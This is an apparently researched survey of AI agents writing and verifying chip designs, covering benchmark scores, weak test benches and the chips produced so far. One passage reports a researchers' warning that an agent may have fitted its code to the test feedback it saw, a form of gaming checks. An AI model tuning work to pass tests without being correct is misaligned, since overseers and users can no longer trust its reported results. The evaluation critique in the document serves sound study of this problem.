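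That left little room for improvement, so the same NVIDIA group built a harder set called CVDP. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems, and 783 passed the quality checks. The tasks include completing and modifying code, fixing bugs, writing tests and answering technical questions. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34% of the code-generation problems in a single attempt.

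A year later, another NVIDIA team reported a score of 100% on VerilogEval, RTLLM, nine CVDP categories and ChipBench, a newer set that draws on open-source processors (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*). Their agent, running GPT-5.3, finished VerilogEval and RTLLM within two rounds of repair but needed 82 rounds for CVDP's code-completion problems. The 100% includes one ChipBench problem that the agent did not pass, because its specification contradicts its test.

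The newest CVDP results come from *ChipArc*, an agent system from the research institute imec that uses the Chinese model Kimi K3.

| Problem set | Solved at first | Solved after repair | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | 86% | 100% | GPT-5.3 agent, Yu and colleagues |
| RTLLM 2.0 | 78% | 100% | GPT-5.3 agent, Yu and colleagues |
| CVDP, 302 single-prompt coding problems | 182 | 286 | Kimi K3, *ChipArc* |
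| CVDP, 75 problems inside larger code collections | 36 | 73 | Kimi K3, *ChipArc* |

Kimi K3's first drafts solved 60% of the 302 problems, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 2025 scores in the same categories average about 43%. First drafts therefore improved by about 17 percentage points, and repeated testing and repair added another 34.

CVDP scores can also come from very different tests. The 302-problem subset omits 187 problems on writing tests and assertions because they need a commercial simulator, according to *ChipCraftBrain* (2026). Studies also differ in the feedback they allow. *Kolpona* (2026) gets 94.9% on VerilogEval with a fairly small open model, but solves only 46 of CVDP's 78 specification-to-code problems with one final answer each. ChipArc solved 77 of the same 78 with feedback from the official tests.

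### Larger designs and separate final tests

Yu and colleagues warn that their agent may have fitted its code to the test messages it saw. They recommend giving agents one set of tests for debugging and keeping another for the final grade.

*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models as agents. The agents had to write FPGA hardware that runs a language model and matches a reference program bit for bit. Such hardware stores intermediate results for later steps, so a wrong stored value may not affect the output until several words later.

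GPT-5.6 Sol produced an acceptable design in 61% of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 56%, GPT-6 Astra in 50% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 48%. Agents did much better when they started from a working accelerator. Graders accepted 48% to 79% of attempts to adapt one, depending on the task, but only 26% to 40% of attempts to build a full-size design from little more than a list of module interfaces.

The information in the error messages mattered just as much. On three tasks, Wang and colleagues varied what a failed test told the agent:

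| Feedback after a failed test | Accepted designs, of 384 attempts |
|---|---|
| The outputs are wrong | 144 |
| Something in storage is wrong | 208 |
| The first wrong stored value, and where it is | 295 |

The models and time limits were the same in all three settings. Agents usually detected the storage fault even with the vaguer storage message, but they repaired it in only 87 of 169 cases, compared with 123 of 166 when they knew its location. Much of the apparent lack of skill in these scores therefore comes from missing information, which better debugging tools could supply.

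### Writing tests and finding bugs

Verification takes about half of project time, so an agent that writes good tests could save more work than one that writes good RTL. Writing tests is a separate skill, however. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 53% of CVDP's single-prompt bugs in one attempt, but wrote acceptable test inputs for only 25% of problems. It wrote an acceptable checker, the part of a test bench that works out the right output and compares it with the actual one, for only 6%.

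Yu and colleagues' agent started even lower on checkers, at 3.8%, but reached 100% after 19 rounds. Its test inputs exercised 97.9% of the average design. This measure, called coverage, does not show whether the tests would detect a wrong result.

Results on real circuit blocks have been weaker. *AgentDV* (2026) had models write tests for nine open-source blocks. At least 90% of Claude's tests passed on six of the blocks, including all of them on a serial port, but only 55% passed on each of two cryptographic blocks. A high pass rate can mean that the tests check very little. On one block, 73% of the tests by Qwen, an open model, passed, compared with 36% of Claude's, but Claude's tests exercised more of the circuit.

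When a design fails a test, it can be hard to tell which of the two is wrong. CorrectBench, by Xu and colleagues, generates several imperfect designs from the same specification and runs the new test bench on all of them. If most of the designs fail, CorrectBench treats the test bench as wrong and rewrites it. This raised the share of usable test benches from 52% to 70%. The method will not work when the model misinterprets the specification the same way every time.

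Test scores are higher for bug fixing, but they overstate how many repairs are correct. ChipArc passed the tests on 54 of 56 bugs planted in larger code collections, but when its developers compared 46 of the repaired files with the originals, they found that 13 repairs were wrong. One of these was wrong only because it made the circuit slower. Another left the planted bug in place, so a network receiver flagged every valid packet as an error.

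### Improving a design that already works

AIChipBench tests optimisation separately. Each agent received a correct design and had to make it at least 5% faster with at most 2% more logic. In 1,536 attempts, the agents submitted a correct design 965 times and met the target 569 times. The median gain among the successes was 12% to 17%, depending on the model. After place and route, 495 of the 569 still met the target.

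Of the four models, Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at improving designs, succeeding in 184 of 384 attempts, but the worst at writing correct ones. A ranking by correctness would therefore be little help to a company choosing a model for optimisation.

These gains are believable because the starting designs were reasonable and the rules limited area. Larger claimed gains are often measured against weak baselines. ChipArc cut the area of an encryption circuit by 68% and the energy per operation by 83%, but its baseline was the model's own first draft, which performed a whole division in one clock cycle and so held the clock to 49 MHz. An experienced engineer would probably not leave it that way, and the paper acknowledges that it made no comparison with an expert design. *PRISM* (2026) measures its gains against RTLLM's published solutions, which exist mainly to show correct behaviour.

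The synthesis tool also matters. *ARES* (2026) uses a commercial one because with a weaker tool, the agent would get credit for rewrites that the commercial tool makes on its own. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) optimises its reference designs before using them as the baseline, for example by using faster multipliers and switching off the clock to idle registers. Good comparison designs are scarce. *POET* (2026) describes a set of 40 expert-written designs as one of the larger ones available.

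Combined scores can hide a bad trade-off. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) takes the geometric mean of the improvement ratios for area, delay and power. A chip with a tenth of the area but twice the delay and power would appeal to few customers, but it scores ∛(10 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.36, which counts as a 36% improvement.

### Starting in a higher-level language

All the agents described so far wrote RTL directly. In high-level synthesis (HLS), an older method, an engineer instead writes C++ with short instructions, such as "start one loop iteration per clock tick", and a compiler works out the registers, memory ports and timing.

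*Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from HLS too. Its 11 tasks came from language-model inference, memory for AI agents, robot vision and other compute-heavy work. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each had up to five one-hour rounds per design. After each round, a script reported whether the design passed a hidden test bench, how fast it ran after place and route, and how much of the FPGA it used. No design could use more than 60% of any FPGA resource.

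The study covered four workflows:

- **Direct RTL:** the agent writes Verilog from the specification.
- **HLS:** the agent writes C++, and AMD's compiler turns it into Verilog.
- **RTL refinement:** the agent improves the Verilog that the HLS compiler produced.
- **C++ refinement:** a specialised compiler writes the C++, and the agent improves it.

The table shows the speed of the HLS designs, before and after RTL refinement, relative to RTL the same model wrote directly. A dash means the model wrote no valid direct RTL to compare with.

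| Task | Gemini: HLS | Gemini: HLS, then RTL | GPT: HLS | GPT: HLS, then RTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 5.43 | not run | 2.40 | not run |
| Attention in a language model | 3.02 | 3.02 | 5.37 | 5.87 |
| Normalisation and linear layer | – | – | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Ranking search results | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compacting stored memory | – | – | 1.75 | 2.02 |
| Selecting memory pages | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
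| Removing duplicate object boxes | 12.35 | 13.82 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Encoding 3D points | 5.56 | 5.69 | 3.53 | 4.19 |
| Stereo matching | 1.73 | 1.95 | 0.54 | 2.09 |

HLS alone was 2.31 times as fast as direct RTL on average, and HLS followed by RTL refinement was 2.62 times as fast. Both averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a single huge ratio. The second excludes matrix multiplication. On the 13 task-model pairs with both figures, HLS alone averaged 2.16 times the speed of direct RTL, so refinement added about 21% and most of the gain came from the move to C++.

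The average is uncertain because each experiment ran only once, and without Gemini's 13.82 it falls to about 2.3. However, the averages exclude three tasks where Gemini failed completely in RTL but succeeded with HLS, so they may understate HLS's advantage.

The duplicate-box task shows what the compiler contributed. An object detector often draws several boxes around one object, and the circuit must repeatedly pick the best box and delete those that overlap it. In C++, Gemini used two short instructions to request 256 parallel units, and the compiler produced 43,914 lines of Verilog. When Gemini wrote the Verilog directly, it wrote 378 lines, with 32 units for picking boxes and 8 for deleting them. That design took 1.86 million clock cycles, compared with 127,000 for the C++ version.

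So Gemini identified that the circuit should be highly parallel, but could not write all the parallel hardware directly in RTL in the time it had. GPT-5.6 Sol could, and its RTL design for this task beat both models' HLS designs. On the six tasks that both models completed in both RTL and HLS, the weaker model achieved 40% of the stronger model's speedup in RTL and 95% in HLS. On these tasks, agents seem to be limited more by the amount of low-level detail they have to get right than by their grasp of the algorithm.

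Another possible reason is that models have been trained on far more C++ than Verilog, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The compiler does seem to handle a step that is hard for models. When *AutoC2V* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to translate C++ into Verilog itself, only 30.5% of its single attempts worked.

Refinement helped where the compiler had not fully simplified a calculation. Two boxes with areas *a* and *b* count as duplicates if their overlap *i* is more than half of their combined area, *a* + *b* − *i*, so the compiler's circuit tested whether *a* + *b* − *i* < 2*i*. GPT rewrote this as *a* + *b* < 3*i*, which removed a subtraction and shortened the clock period from 3.60 to 3.31 nanoseconds. In the C++ refinement workflow, the agents made a convolution circuit 1.7 and 3.3 times as fast and matrix multiplication 1.2 and 1.3 times as fast, but could not improve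 a third design whose simulations took too long.

Ding and colleagues suggest that these trade-offs are largely the same for other kinds of chip, which is doubtful where area matters. Gemini's HLS design for the duplicate-box task used about 118,000 of the FPGA's logic units, while its direct RTL used 5,454. This test has no penalty for using spare logic on an FPGA, but a circuit 22 times as large would cost substantially more to make on a manufactured chip. One of the researchers, Jason Cong, declares a financial interest in AMD, which makes the compiler.

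### Wrong designs that pass

Mutation testing measures how good a test bench is. A program plants a small fault in a correct design, such as "less than or equal" in place of "less than", and checks whether the test bench detects it.

Bhadra planted faults in 46 of RTLLM's 50 designs to see whether the test benches would catch them. For 72% of the designs, the test bench caught fewer than 95% of the faults. Three test benches caught none, and two of those missed even an inverted main output. The official solution to another problem fails that problem's test. Some planted faults do not change a circuit's behaviour, so these figures may understate the share of real faults the test benches catch. ChipArc used formal proof to exclude such faults and found that CVDP's tests still caught only 74% of the rest, against 93% for ChipBench's.

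They also examined 448 of ChipArc's CVDP designs that had passed. At least 31, or 7%, were wrong, and the true number is probably higher because they had a reference for fewer than half. One stopwatch had passed by luck and failed on 21 of 40 reruns with different random inputs. After they added tests for the errors they found, ChipArc's score fell from 286 to 275 on the 302 problems and from 73 to 64 on the 75 larger ones.

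Separate final tests help, but faulty designs can still pass them. Wang and colleagues took 69 designs that had passed AIChipBench's hidden tests and ran each on 32 new input sequences. Although 96% of these runs were correct, 45 of the 69 designs failed at least once within the length the original tests covered. Most failures occurred after a reset, during a memory delay or when the design started with data already in storage.

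### Leaked answers and scarce code

VerilogEval and RTLLM have been public for years, so models may have been trained on their problems. *VeriContaminated* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) looked for statistical signs of this and called the contamination a critical concern. A later survey, *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026), summarises the result as nearly 100% contamination of VerilogEval in most commercial models.

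A model may have seen a benchmark problem in training without needing to remember it to solve it. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) reworded the specifications in VerilogEval and RTLLM without changing their meaning. GPT-5.4's score rose by 1.3 percentage points on VerilogEval and 2 on RTLLM, so it was not relying on the exact wording, though it could still have remembered the solutions. Leakage probably inflates scores on these older benchmarks somewhat, but it cannot explain success on CVDP's newly written problems, whose solutions NVIDIA keeps private.

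The shortage of public hardware code makes leakage harder to avoid. Companies keep their designs secret, and hardware languages make up less than 0.1% of public code collections, as Youngman and colleagues note. Xu and colleagues report that the available code rarely comes with a matching specification. Developers therefore train and test models on much the same small pool of code, unless they pay engineers to write new problems.

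### From a score to a chip project

A high score is good evidence that an agent can write a module when the specification is clear and a test takes minutes. Solving these problems is also cheap, with ChipArc spending between $1 and $2 on models per solved CVDP problem. Design size is less of an obstacle than it was. Youngman and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which models failed completely on designs above roughly 3,500 lines, but in AIChipBench the median accepted design built from interfaces had more than 6,000 lines on every task.

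The scores are a much weaker guide to whole chips than to single modules, because small error rates compound. If 7% of passing modules were wrong and the errors were independent, a chip with 50 such modules would have about a 3% chance of having no faulty modules. Someone still has to find the errors that the tests missed. Specifications in real projects are also often incomplete or change midway.

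Slow feedback is another difference. One full check of a mid-sized AIChipBench design takes 162 minutes, so an agent can run at most four in a 12-hour attempt. Yu and colleagues expect feedback on power, performance and area to take days or weeks for some designs, which would rule out the 82 rounds of repair that their agent needed on CVDP.

Modules that work separately can fail when combined. Wang and colleagues built reference hardware for a larger language model. Every operation and layer passed its own tests, but the assembled design failed 18 test cases, and two further revisions did not fix them all.

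## Demonstrations: complete chips designed by AI agents

Writing one module from a clear specification is a small part of a chip project. Since 2023, several groups have tried to use AI to design whole chips, and in 2026 language-model agents turned short specifications into layouts for small processors and accelerators in hours or weeks. Most of these designs exist only in simulation or on an FPGA, and most of the information about them comes from their developers.

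### The first manufactured examples

Chip-Chat, a 2023 project at New York University, paired a hardware engineer with GPT-4 to write a small 8-bit processor. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, the independent researcher Hsu (2026) reports that the design reached tape-out but needed extensive human guidance.

In the same year, the Chinese Academy of Sciences designed a processor without using a language model, in work that is now part of its QiMeng project. A program inferred the processor's logic from examples of correct inputs and outputs. RISC-V International's *Chinese Researchers Used AI to Design RISC-V CPU in Under 5 Hours* (2023) reports that this took under five hours, about 1,000 times faster than a human team. Fudzilla reports that the chip was manufactured in a 65-nanometre process and ran Linux at up to 300 MHz. It was about as fast as an Intel i486,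 a processor from 1989.

The researchers gave the design's accuracy as 99.99999999999%, or one error in 10¹³. If one clock tick in 10¹³ went wrong, a chip at 300 MHz would make an error about every nine hours, which is too often for a commercial processor. Real errors would cluster on particular inputs, so the chip might run for months or fail immediately, depending on the program.

A Princeton group led by Kaushik Sengupta used AI to design radio circuits. Its neural network predicts how a pattern of metal on a chip will affect high-frequency signals, which replaces a slow physical simulation, and a search program uses these predictions to find patterns with the desired behaviour. The group manufactured and measured some of the designs, which had irregular shapes unlike those an engineer would draw. These were components such as amplifiers, so they provide little evidence about whether AI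 can design a processor.

### The 2026 designs

| Design | Developer | What people supplied | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore, a small processor | Verkor | A 219-word specification | Laid out for an academic process |
| A simpler processor | Hsu | Specifications of 50 to 100 lines | Laid out for an academic process and an older real one |
| VerTQ, an accelerator for language models | Verkor | About a page of requirements, the algorithm's paper and a software version | Laid out for an FPGA, tested in simulation |
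| Redwood, an accelerator for robots and drones | Architect Labs | A specification by two architects | A smaller version runs on an FPGA |
| Frostbite, a processor with a new instruction set | Architect Labs | A choice of 25 test programs | Laid out, tested in simulation |

### From a specification to a layout

VerCore is the clearest example of how an agent does this work. It is a processor core for RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use. Its five stages fetch an instruction, decode it, calculate, access memory and store the result. The stages run at the same time, each on a different instruction.

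Krishna and colleagues gave their agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word specification that settled most of the architecture, including the instruction set, the five pipeline stages and the type of register storage. It also set targets of a 1.6 GHz clock rate and an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Without the second target, the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled branches much more slowly. Design Conductor could also use the RISC-V manuals, a compiler, the open-source layout software OpenROAD, and Spike, a trusted software model of a RISC-V processor.

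Design Conductor first wrote a design proposal that described each stage and what should happen when instructions conflict. A subagent reviewed the plan for the multiplier by tracing seven cases cycle by cycle, such as a multiplication next to a branch. It approved the plan but raised two major and three minor concerns. Design Conductor then wrote Verilog and a test bench for each module, and moved on only when the module passed.

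Next it joined the modules, ran the same programs on the simulated processor and on Spike, and compared their register writes and memory accesses. The comparison exposed the jump fault described earlier. The third register write should have put the hexadecimal value 3224 into register x2, but the processor put 300c into register x5. That write came from the instruction at address 200c, which a jump from 2008 to 2020 should have skipped.

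The design proposal already specified that a jump must replace this instruction with an empty slot, so the error was in the Verilog. The agent worked out a fix, changed the code and reran the tests. It repeated this cycle until every test program passed, including CoreMark, a standard processor benchmark.

Design Conductor worked on speed only after that. It ran place and route, read the timing reports and rewrote the slow parts of the circuit. Its early designs often passed results between stages along paths that were too long. It once assumed that fewer dependent lines of Verilog would make a faster circuit, as if the code were software, and corrected itself after reading the timing results. Another time, when the design missed its timing target, Design Conductor tried to add pipeline stages before looking for a simpler cause.

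The agent also took two versions to layout, one that lost one clock cycle after each taken branch and one that lost two. The first had more logic on its slowest path, but the agent found it could still run fast enough and kept it. Krishna and colleagues stopped the run after it had used a certain number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The final design reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target.

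### How good is VerCore?

Krishna and colleagues compare VerCore's CoreMark score of 3,261 with that of the Celeron SU2300, a low-cost Intel laptop chip that they date to 2011. This gives a rough sense of scale, but it compares a simulated core without its own caches to a complete commercial chip. A more useful baseline would be an open-source five-stage core laid out by experienced engineers with the same tools for the same academic process.

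Using publicly available Claude models and the same open layout tools as VerCore, Hsu produced a five-stage RISC-V core that ran at 1.50 GHz in the same manufacturing process, slightly faster than VerCore. Four runs, covering two designs and two processes, took 2 hours 34 minutes and cost $9.80 in tokens. Hsu's core is simpler than VerCore, with no multiplier and a loss of two clock cycles on a taken branch, and the agent started from an existing layout configuration for a similar processor. Even so, about 1.5 GHz is evidently not a demanding target for a core of this type in this process.

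It is unclear how many tokens the agent used to design VerCore. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* and Hsu both report tens of billions. Krishna and colleagues give that figure as the amount of work an agent like theirs must be able to handle, but do not say how many tokens VerCore took.

Verkor also promised to publish the Verilog and the scripts for rebuilding the layout. It told Tom's Hardware that it would do so by the end of April, and that it planned to show VerCore on an FPGA at the Design Automation Conference (DAC), the industry's main annual meeting. Verkor's next paper, dated 7 May, does not link to the files, and there is no clear public record of the FPGA demonstration. Outsiders cannot verify VerCore's results until they can rerun the tests and the layout.

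### Where runs break down

Hsu also tried to make the simpler core faster by shortening the clock period from 676 to 640 picoseconds without changing the Verilog. Signals then arrived late on 27 paths, by up to 6.65 picoseconds. Most of the late paths were in the logic that checks whether an instruction needs a result still in the pipeline. One signal there had to drive 66 gates, and larger gates could not make up the time. Hsu suggests duplicating the register that drives the signal or moving the comparison one stage earlier, but either change would require editing the Verilog.

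An agent has to recognise whether a timing problem lies in the circuit or in the layout settings. *Design Conductor 2.0* reports that Verkor's agent sometimes proposed complicated changes to the Verilog when a small change to a layout script would have been enough. The agent also set itself clock targets that were too high.

All of Hsu's layouts were free of routing violations, such as wires that touch or run too close together. Other agents using the same open tools still produce some layouts with these violations, which a factory will not accept.

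Hsu's functional checks were less thorough. For the first design, Hsu compared only the number of instructions that the design and Spike executed in each of 40 standard tests. The difference was 4,991 every time. Hsu attributes this to Spike's overhead and treats it as proof that both followed the same sequence. Matching counts do not prove that, although the design did pass all 40 tests. In an earlier set of ten runs, Hsu's agents made an average of 2.8 Verilog errors per run before reaching a clean layout.

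People can also take a larger part in the work. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a human set the goals, suggested techniques such as executing instructions out of order, and approved the results. Agents extended an existing simple core. The agents that did the detailed work ran 115 simulations and 40 FPGA implementations, but only 4 tests on the physical board. Simulation takes the fewest resources of these steps, so it makes sense to reject most bad ideas at that stage.

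### A design with no model to copy

Five-stage RISC-V cores are a standard student exercise, and models have probably seen many of them in training. *Design Conductor 2.0* calls this objection "specious", but Verkor's later accelerator, VerTQ, is a better answer to it because Verkor knew of no existing hardware for the method VerTQ runs. That method is TurboQuant, a Google technique for compressing the data a language model keeps in memory while generating text.

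The agent that designed VerTQ received about a page of requirements, the TurboQuant paper and a software version. In 80 hours it chose most of the architecture and produced the Verilog, the tests and a layout for a large FPGA. The full design has 5,129 arithmetic units. The layout spans three of the FPGA's four pieces of silicon, and the agent planned the architecture so that few signals would have to cross between them.

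Checking VerTQ was harder than checking VerCore because there was no exact answer to compare with. The agent used less precise numbers than the software version to save area, so small differences between the two were normal. Any of them could still have been a bug, so the agent had to trace each one to its cause. Most were harmless rounding, but one came from the unit for calculating exponentials, whose polynomial was too inaccurate for some inputs. The agent replaced that polynomial with a more accurate fifth-degree one.

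Verkor tested VerTQ only in simulation. Its simulation servers could run a complete language model with just 64 tokens of text, whereas a realistic test might use 32,000. The tests could therefore have missed errors that build up over a long text.

The project's tokens cost 12 times as much as VerCore's, though Verkor gives neither amount in dollars. Adding a feature to an existing open-source network switch cost 20% less than VerCore and took under four hours, but people had written detailed instructions for that task, down to the number of adders. The cost of running an agent therefore depends heavily on how much of the design people have already worked out.

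Verkor's best comparison with a commercial product involves a much smaller circuit. Its agent designed an FPGA floating-point adder that runs at 896 MHz. Verkor says this adder is faster than the one in the FPGA maker's library but uses slightly more logic. The library is a strong baseline because the FPGA maker has an incentive to optimise it. The comparison shows that an agent can compete on a small, well-defined part, where it can try many layout settings and check the result against a standard software library.

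### Redwood

The startup Architect Labs wants to compete with Broadcom and Marvell in designing custom chips for other companies, according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*. In August 2026 it announced Redwood, an accelerator that runs language models on robots, drones and other low-power devices. Two human architects wrote the specification. *Redwood* (2026) reports that the company's AI system then produced the rest of the design in under two weeks, including the Verilog, test benches, formal proofs and the software that runs on the chip.

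Redwood got further than Verkor's designs because it runs on real hardware. A smaller version, Redwood Nano, runs Llama and Qwen models with billions of parameters on an AMD FPGA at 250 MHz, and Architect Labs says it gave live demonstrations at DAC. At that speed, an FPGA runs 900 billion clock cycles in an hour, far more than a simulator could, which would have exposed many common faults.

According to the press release, the first version moved to the FPGA also contained "zero bugs", which can only mean that nobody had found any. Architect Labs reports that its tests covered more than 95% of both the code and the planned test situations in every block. Bugs could remain despite this coverage because the same AI system wrote both the design and the tests.

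The performance claim is less well supported than the demonstration. Architect Labs projects that in Samsung's 8-nanometre process, Redwood would deliver 1.75 times the throughput of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano at 1.9 times lower power, or about 3.4 times the performance per watt. This projection compares measured figures for the Jetson with estimates for Redwood scaled from an FPGA. Such estimates can be wrong because FPGAs and dedicated chips differ greatly in wiring, memory and power use. The analyst Peddie fairly calls the project "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*.

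The Jetson's performance is also improving. According to R&D World, a software upgrade had already raised its peak AI performance from 40 to 67 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA has announced a successor for the first half of 2027 that it says will double the upgraded version's performance. Redwood will have to compete with that successor if it reaches the market at all.

Redwood's most useful feature may be how quickly its developers can change it. Architect Labs says its system can turn a changed specification into tested hardware on the FPGA in under 48 hours, except when full-chip runs must wait for the EDA tools. If that is true, a customer could try several designs on real workloads before paying for masks. The company also says that a Qwen model running on Redwood helped design the next version, but gives no measure of how much it contributed.

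### Frostbite

Three months later, Architect Labs presented a more ambitious design called Frostbite, a general-purpose processor with a new instruction set. The company says in *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) that AI agents developed it from the architecture to the final layout.

Frostbite uses interaction nets, an existing idea from computer science. An interaction net represents a program as a graph, which the hardware runs by repeatedly rewriting connected pairs of nodes. The pairs never overlap, so the hardware can rewrite them in any order, or all at once, and get the same result. An ordinary program can read or change shared data from almost anywhere, so a fast processor needs extra circuitry to work out which instructions depend on each other.

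Architect Labs gives the example of placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none attacks another. The search takes 3,183 rewrites, but the longest chain that must happen in sequence is only 262 steps, so on average about 12 rewrites can run at once. Each value also has a single owner, so the processor can keep data in small memories near where it is used, instead of in large shared caches.

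TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) explains that people chose the 25 programs used to judge the processor, and that the agents could tune the design on ten of them. The agents read research papers, compared ideas in Python models and settled on one concept, described in a 141-page document. After the first round of Verilog, Architect Labs deleted the document because many of its estimates had been far off. Such early estimates are unreliable in human projects too, and the agents could correct them by building the design.

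In simulation, the 7-nanometre design achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of an existing processor core. *Frostbite, la CPU progettata dall'AI promette 4,59x per watt* (Dosi, 2026) also reports this result. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) gives a ratio of 3.83 on the 15 programs that the agents had not used for tuning, which implies a ratio of about six on the ten tuning programs. The choice of programs may explain some of the difference, but 3.83 is the better guide to performance on new programs.

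Keeping 15 programs back was good practice, and a gain of 3.83 would be very large for a general-purpose processor, but there are reasons to expect less in practice. Architect Labs added five of the 15 programs later, although its summary describes all 25 as initially chosen. It also reduced three programs based on a standard benchmark to a 64th of their usual size. Small problems suit a processor that relies on small local memories, so the advantage could shrink when the data no longer fits.

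Architect Labs describes the baseline as a modern "superscalar" core, which can start several instructions per tick, and Downing specifies that it runs them in order. In-order cores are slower than the best processors but often use less energy per instruction, so this one is a reasonable baseline for testing efficiency. It is a poor baseline for programs such as matrix multiplication, which people who care about efficiency already run on graphics processors or other parallel hardware. Existing software would also have to be recompiled or rewritten to run on the new instruction set.

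### What manufacturing would test

At least one person has used agents to take a design to tape-out. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one developer directed a group of AI agents in evenings and weekends. In five weeks, they went from empty code repositories to submitting a design with machine-checked proofs to a community shuttle, which puts many small designs on one wafer to share the cost. Expert teams needed years for earlier systems with proofs at every layer. The proofs address the weakness of tests written by the same AI, since a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but people still have to make sure that the theorem describes what they want.

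These projects show that agents can carry out every design step from specification to layout for a small processor or accelerator. They provide no evidence about yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, and an academic process cannot supply real yield data. Transistors also vary in speed from one chip to the next, so engineers design for slow ones as well as typical ones. Verkor's encryption circuit, another of its 2026 designs, reaches 3.2 GHz in the academic process with typical transistors, but a commercial version would have to be rated for slower ones.

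Reliability is just as uncertain. At VerCore's clock rate of 1.48 billion cycles per second, a simulator that manages 100,000 cycles per second would need about four hours to simulate one second of operation. Such testing can't find faults that appear once a day, or only in a hot chip with a noisy power supply. Running the design on an FPGA helps find rare logic errors, but not problems caused by heat, ageing or manufacturing defects in the final chip.

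Nobody has yet tested whether an agent can compete with an experienced team by giving both the same specification, tools and manufacturing process and comparing the finished chips. Such a test would be affordable for a core as small as VerCore. It should also measure how much human work the agent still needs. Verkor told Tom's Hardware that a production-ready chip would still need an estimated five to ten experts to guide the system, and *Design Conductor 2.0* identifies human review as the main bottleneck.

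## Small circuits rewritten by AI in manufactured chips

NVIDIA, Google and OpenAI have each used AI to look for a smaller or faster version of an arithmetic circuit, such as an adder, that computes the same thing. This is a much smaller job than designing a whole processor. NVIDIA's circuits are in GPUs that it sells in large numbers, OpenAI's are in chip samples that it is still testing, and Google says it has put at least one into an upcoming TPU. Most published figures are for a single block, and the saving for a whole chip is much smaller.

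### How PrefixRL designs an adder

People add numbers on paper one digit at a time from the right, and carry a 1 when a column overflows. The simplest adder circuit does the same. It is small but slow, because the leftmost digit of a 64-bit sum may have to wait for a carry that starts at the rightmost. Faster adders work out in advance how an incoming carry will affect whole groups of digits.

A digit position creates a carry if both input digits are 1, and passes on an incoming carry if exactly one of them is. Two neighbouring groups of positions can be combined into one, which creates a carry if the left group does, or if the right group does and the left group passes it on. The combined group passes on an incoming carry only if both groups do. Different groupings give the same sum but lead to circuits of different size and speed.

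A simple adder with four positions, numbered 0 to 3 from the right, combines position 1 with position 0, then brings in position 2, then position 3, which makes three operations in a row. A faster adder combines 3 with 2 while it is combining 1 with 0, and then joins the two pairs. It also needs a fourth operation for the group from 2 to 0, which takes up more area, but the adder is faster because no signal passes through more than two operations.

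*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) describes an NVIDIA system that learns to make these choices by reinforcement learning. The system represents the adder as a graph on a grid. Each square stands for one possible operation, and its row and column give the leftmost and rightmost positions in the group. On every turn, the system adds or deletes one operation. A short program then fills in any missing operation that the others depend on, so every graph is a correct adder. A 32-bit adder has 465 optional squares, which allows up to 2⁴⁶⁵, or about 10¹⁴⁰, combinations.

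After each change, a synthesis tool turns the graph into gates, optimises them for four speed targets and reports the area and delay. The reward is the reduction in area and delay, with a weight that sets how much each one counts. Roy and colleagues used 15 weights to get adders ranging from small and slow to large and fast. They left out power because simulating it would have taken too much computation, although NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* says power closely follows area in these circuits.

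Synthesising one 64-bit adder takes about 36 seconds, so Roy and colleagues ran 192 synthesis processes in parallel. Training for 64 bits took half a million steps and about five days. They also trained a version of the system on a simple formula for area and delay instead of synthesis results. Its 32-bit adders scored better on the formula than those from an earlier study that used simulated annealing. After synthesis, they were worse than adders from an older search method and a textbook design from 1960. AlphaChip has the same problem with its proxy cost, but PrefixRL can avoid it because synthesis takes seconds instead of hours.

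### What PrefixRL saved

Roy and colleagues compared PrefixRL's adders with textbook adders and with those found by other researchers' search methods, using the same open-source synthesis tool for all of them. At equal delay, PrefixRL's 32-bit adders took up 2% to 8% less area over most of the delay range, and 16.0% less at best. Its 64-bit adders typically took up 12% to 20% less area in the middle of the range, and 30.2% less at best. The largest savings came at demanding speed targets.

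In a second test, more relevant to a chip company, Roy and colleagues synthesised seven of the adders with a commercial tool for an 8-nanometre industrial process. An engineer would normally use adders from the tool's own library. PrefixRL's adders were smaller and faster than the library's at every speed target except the most demanding one, even though the system had trained on different software and a different process. NVIDIA later reported a 64-bit adder 25% smaller than the commercial tool's at the same delay. Training for 64-bit adders took more than 32,000 GPU-hours, but a company can reuse a good adder thousands of times.

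In March 2026, Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said PrefixRL's circuits look "bizarre" and are 20% to 30% better than human designs (*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*). That range matches the best results for 64-bit adders but is well above the usual saving for 32-bit adders.

According to NVIDIA, its Hopper GPUs contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. An instance is one copy of a design, so the number of different designs could be far smaller. Hopper has been in volume production for years, so the circuits evidently work. NVIDIA does not say how much smaller or faster the circuits made Hopper.

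### How AlphaEvolve edited a TPU circuit

PrefixRL can only design circuits that fit its grid. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve edits program code, so engineers can apply it to any circuit described in Verilog if a script can score the result.

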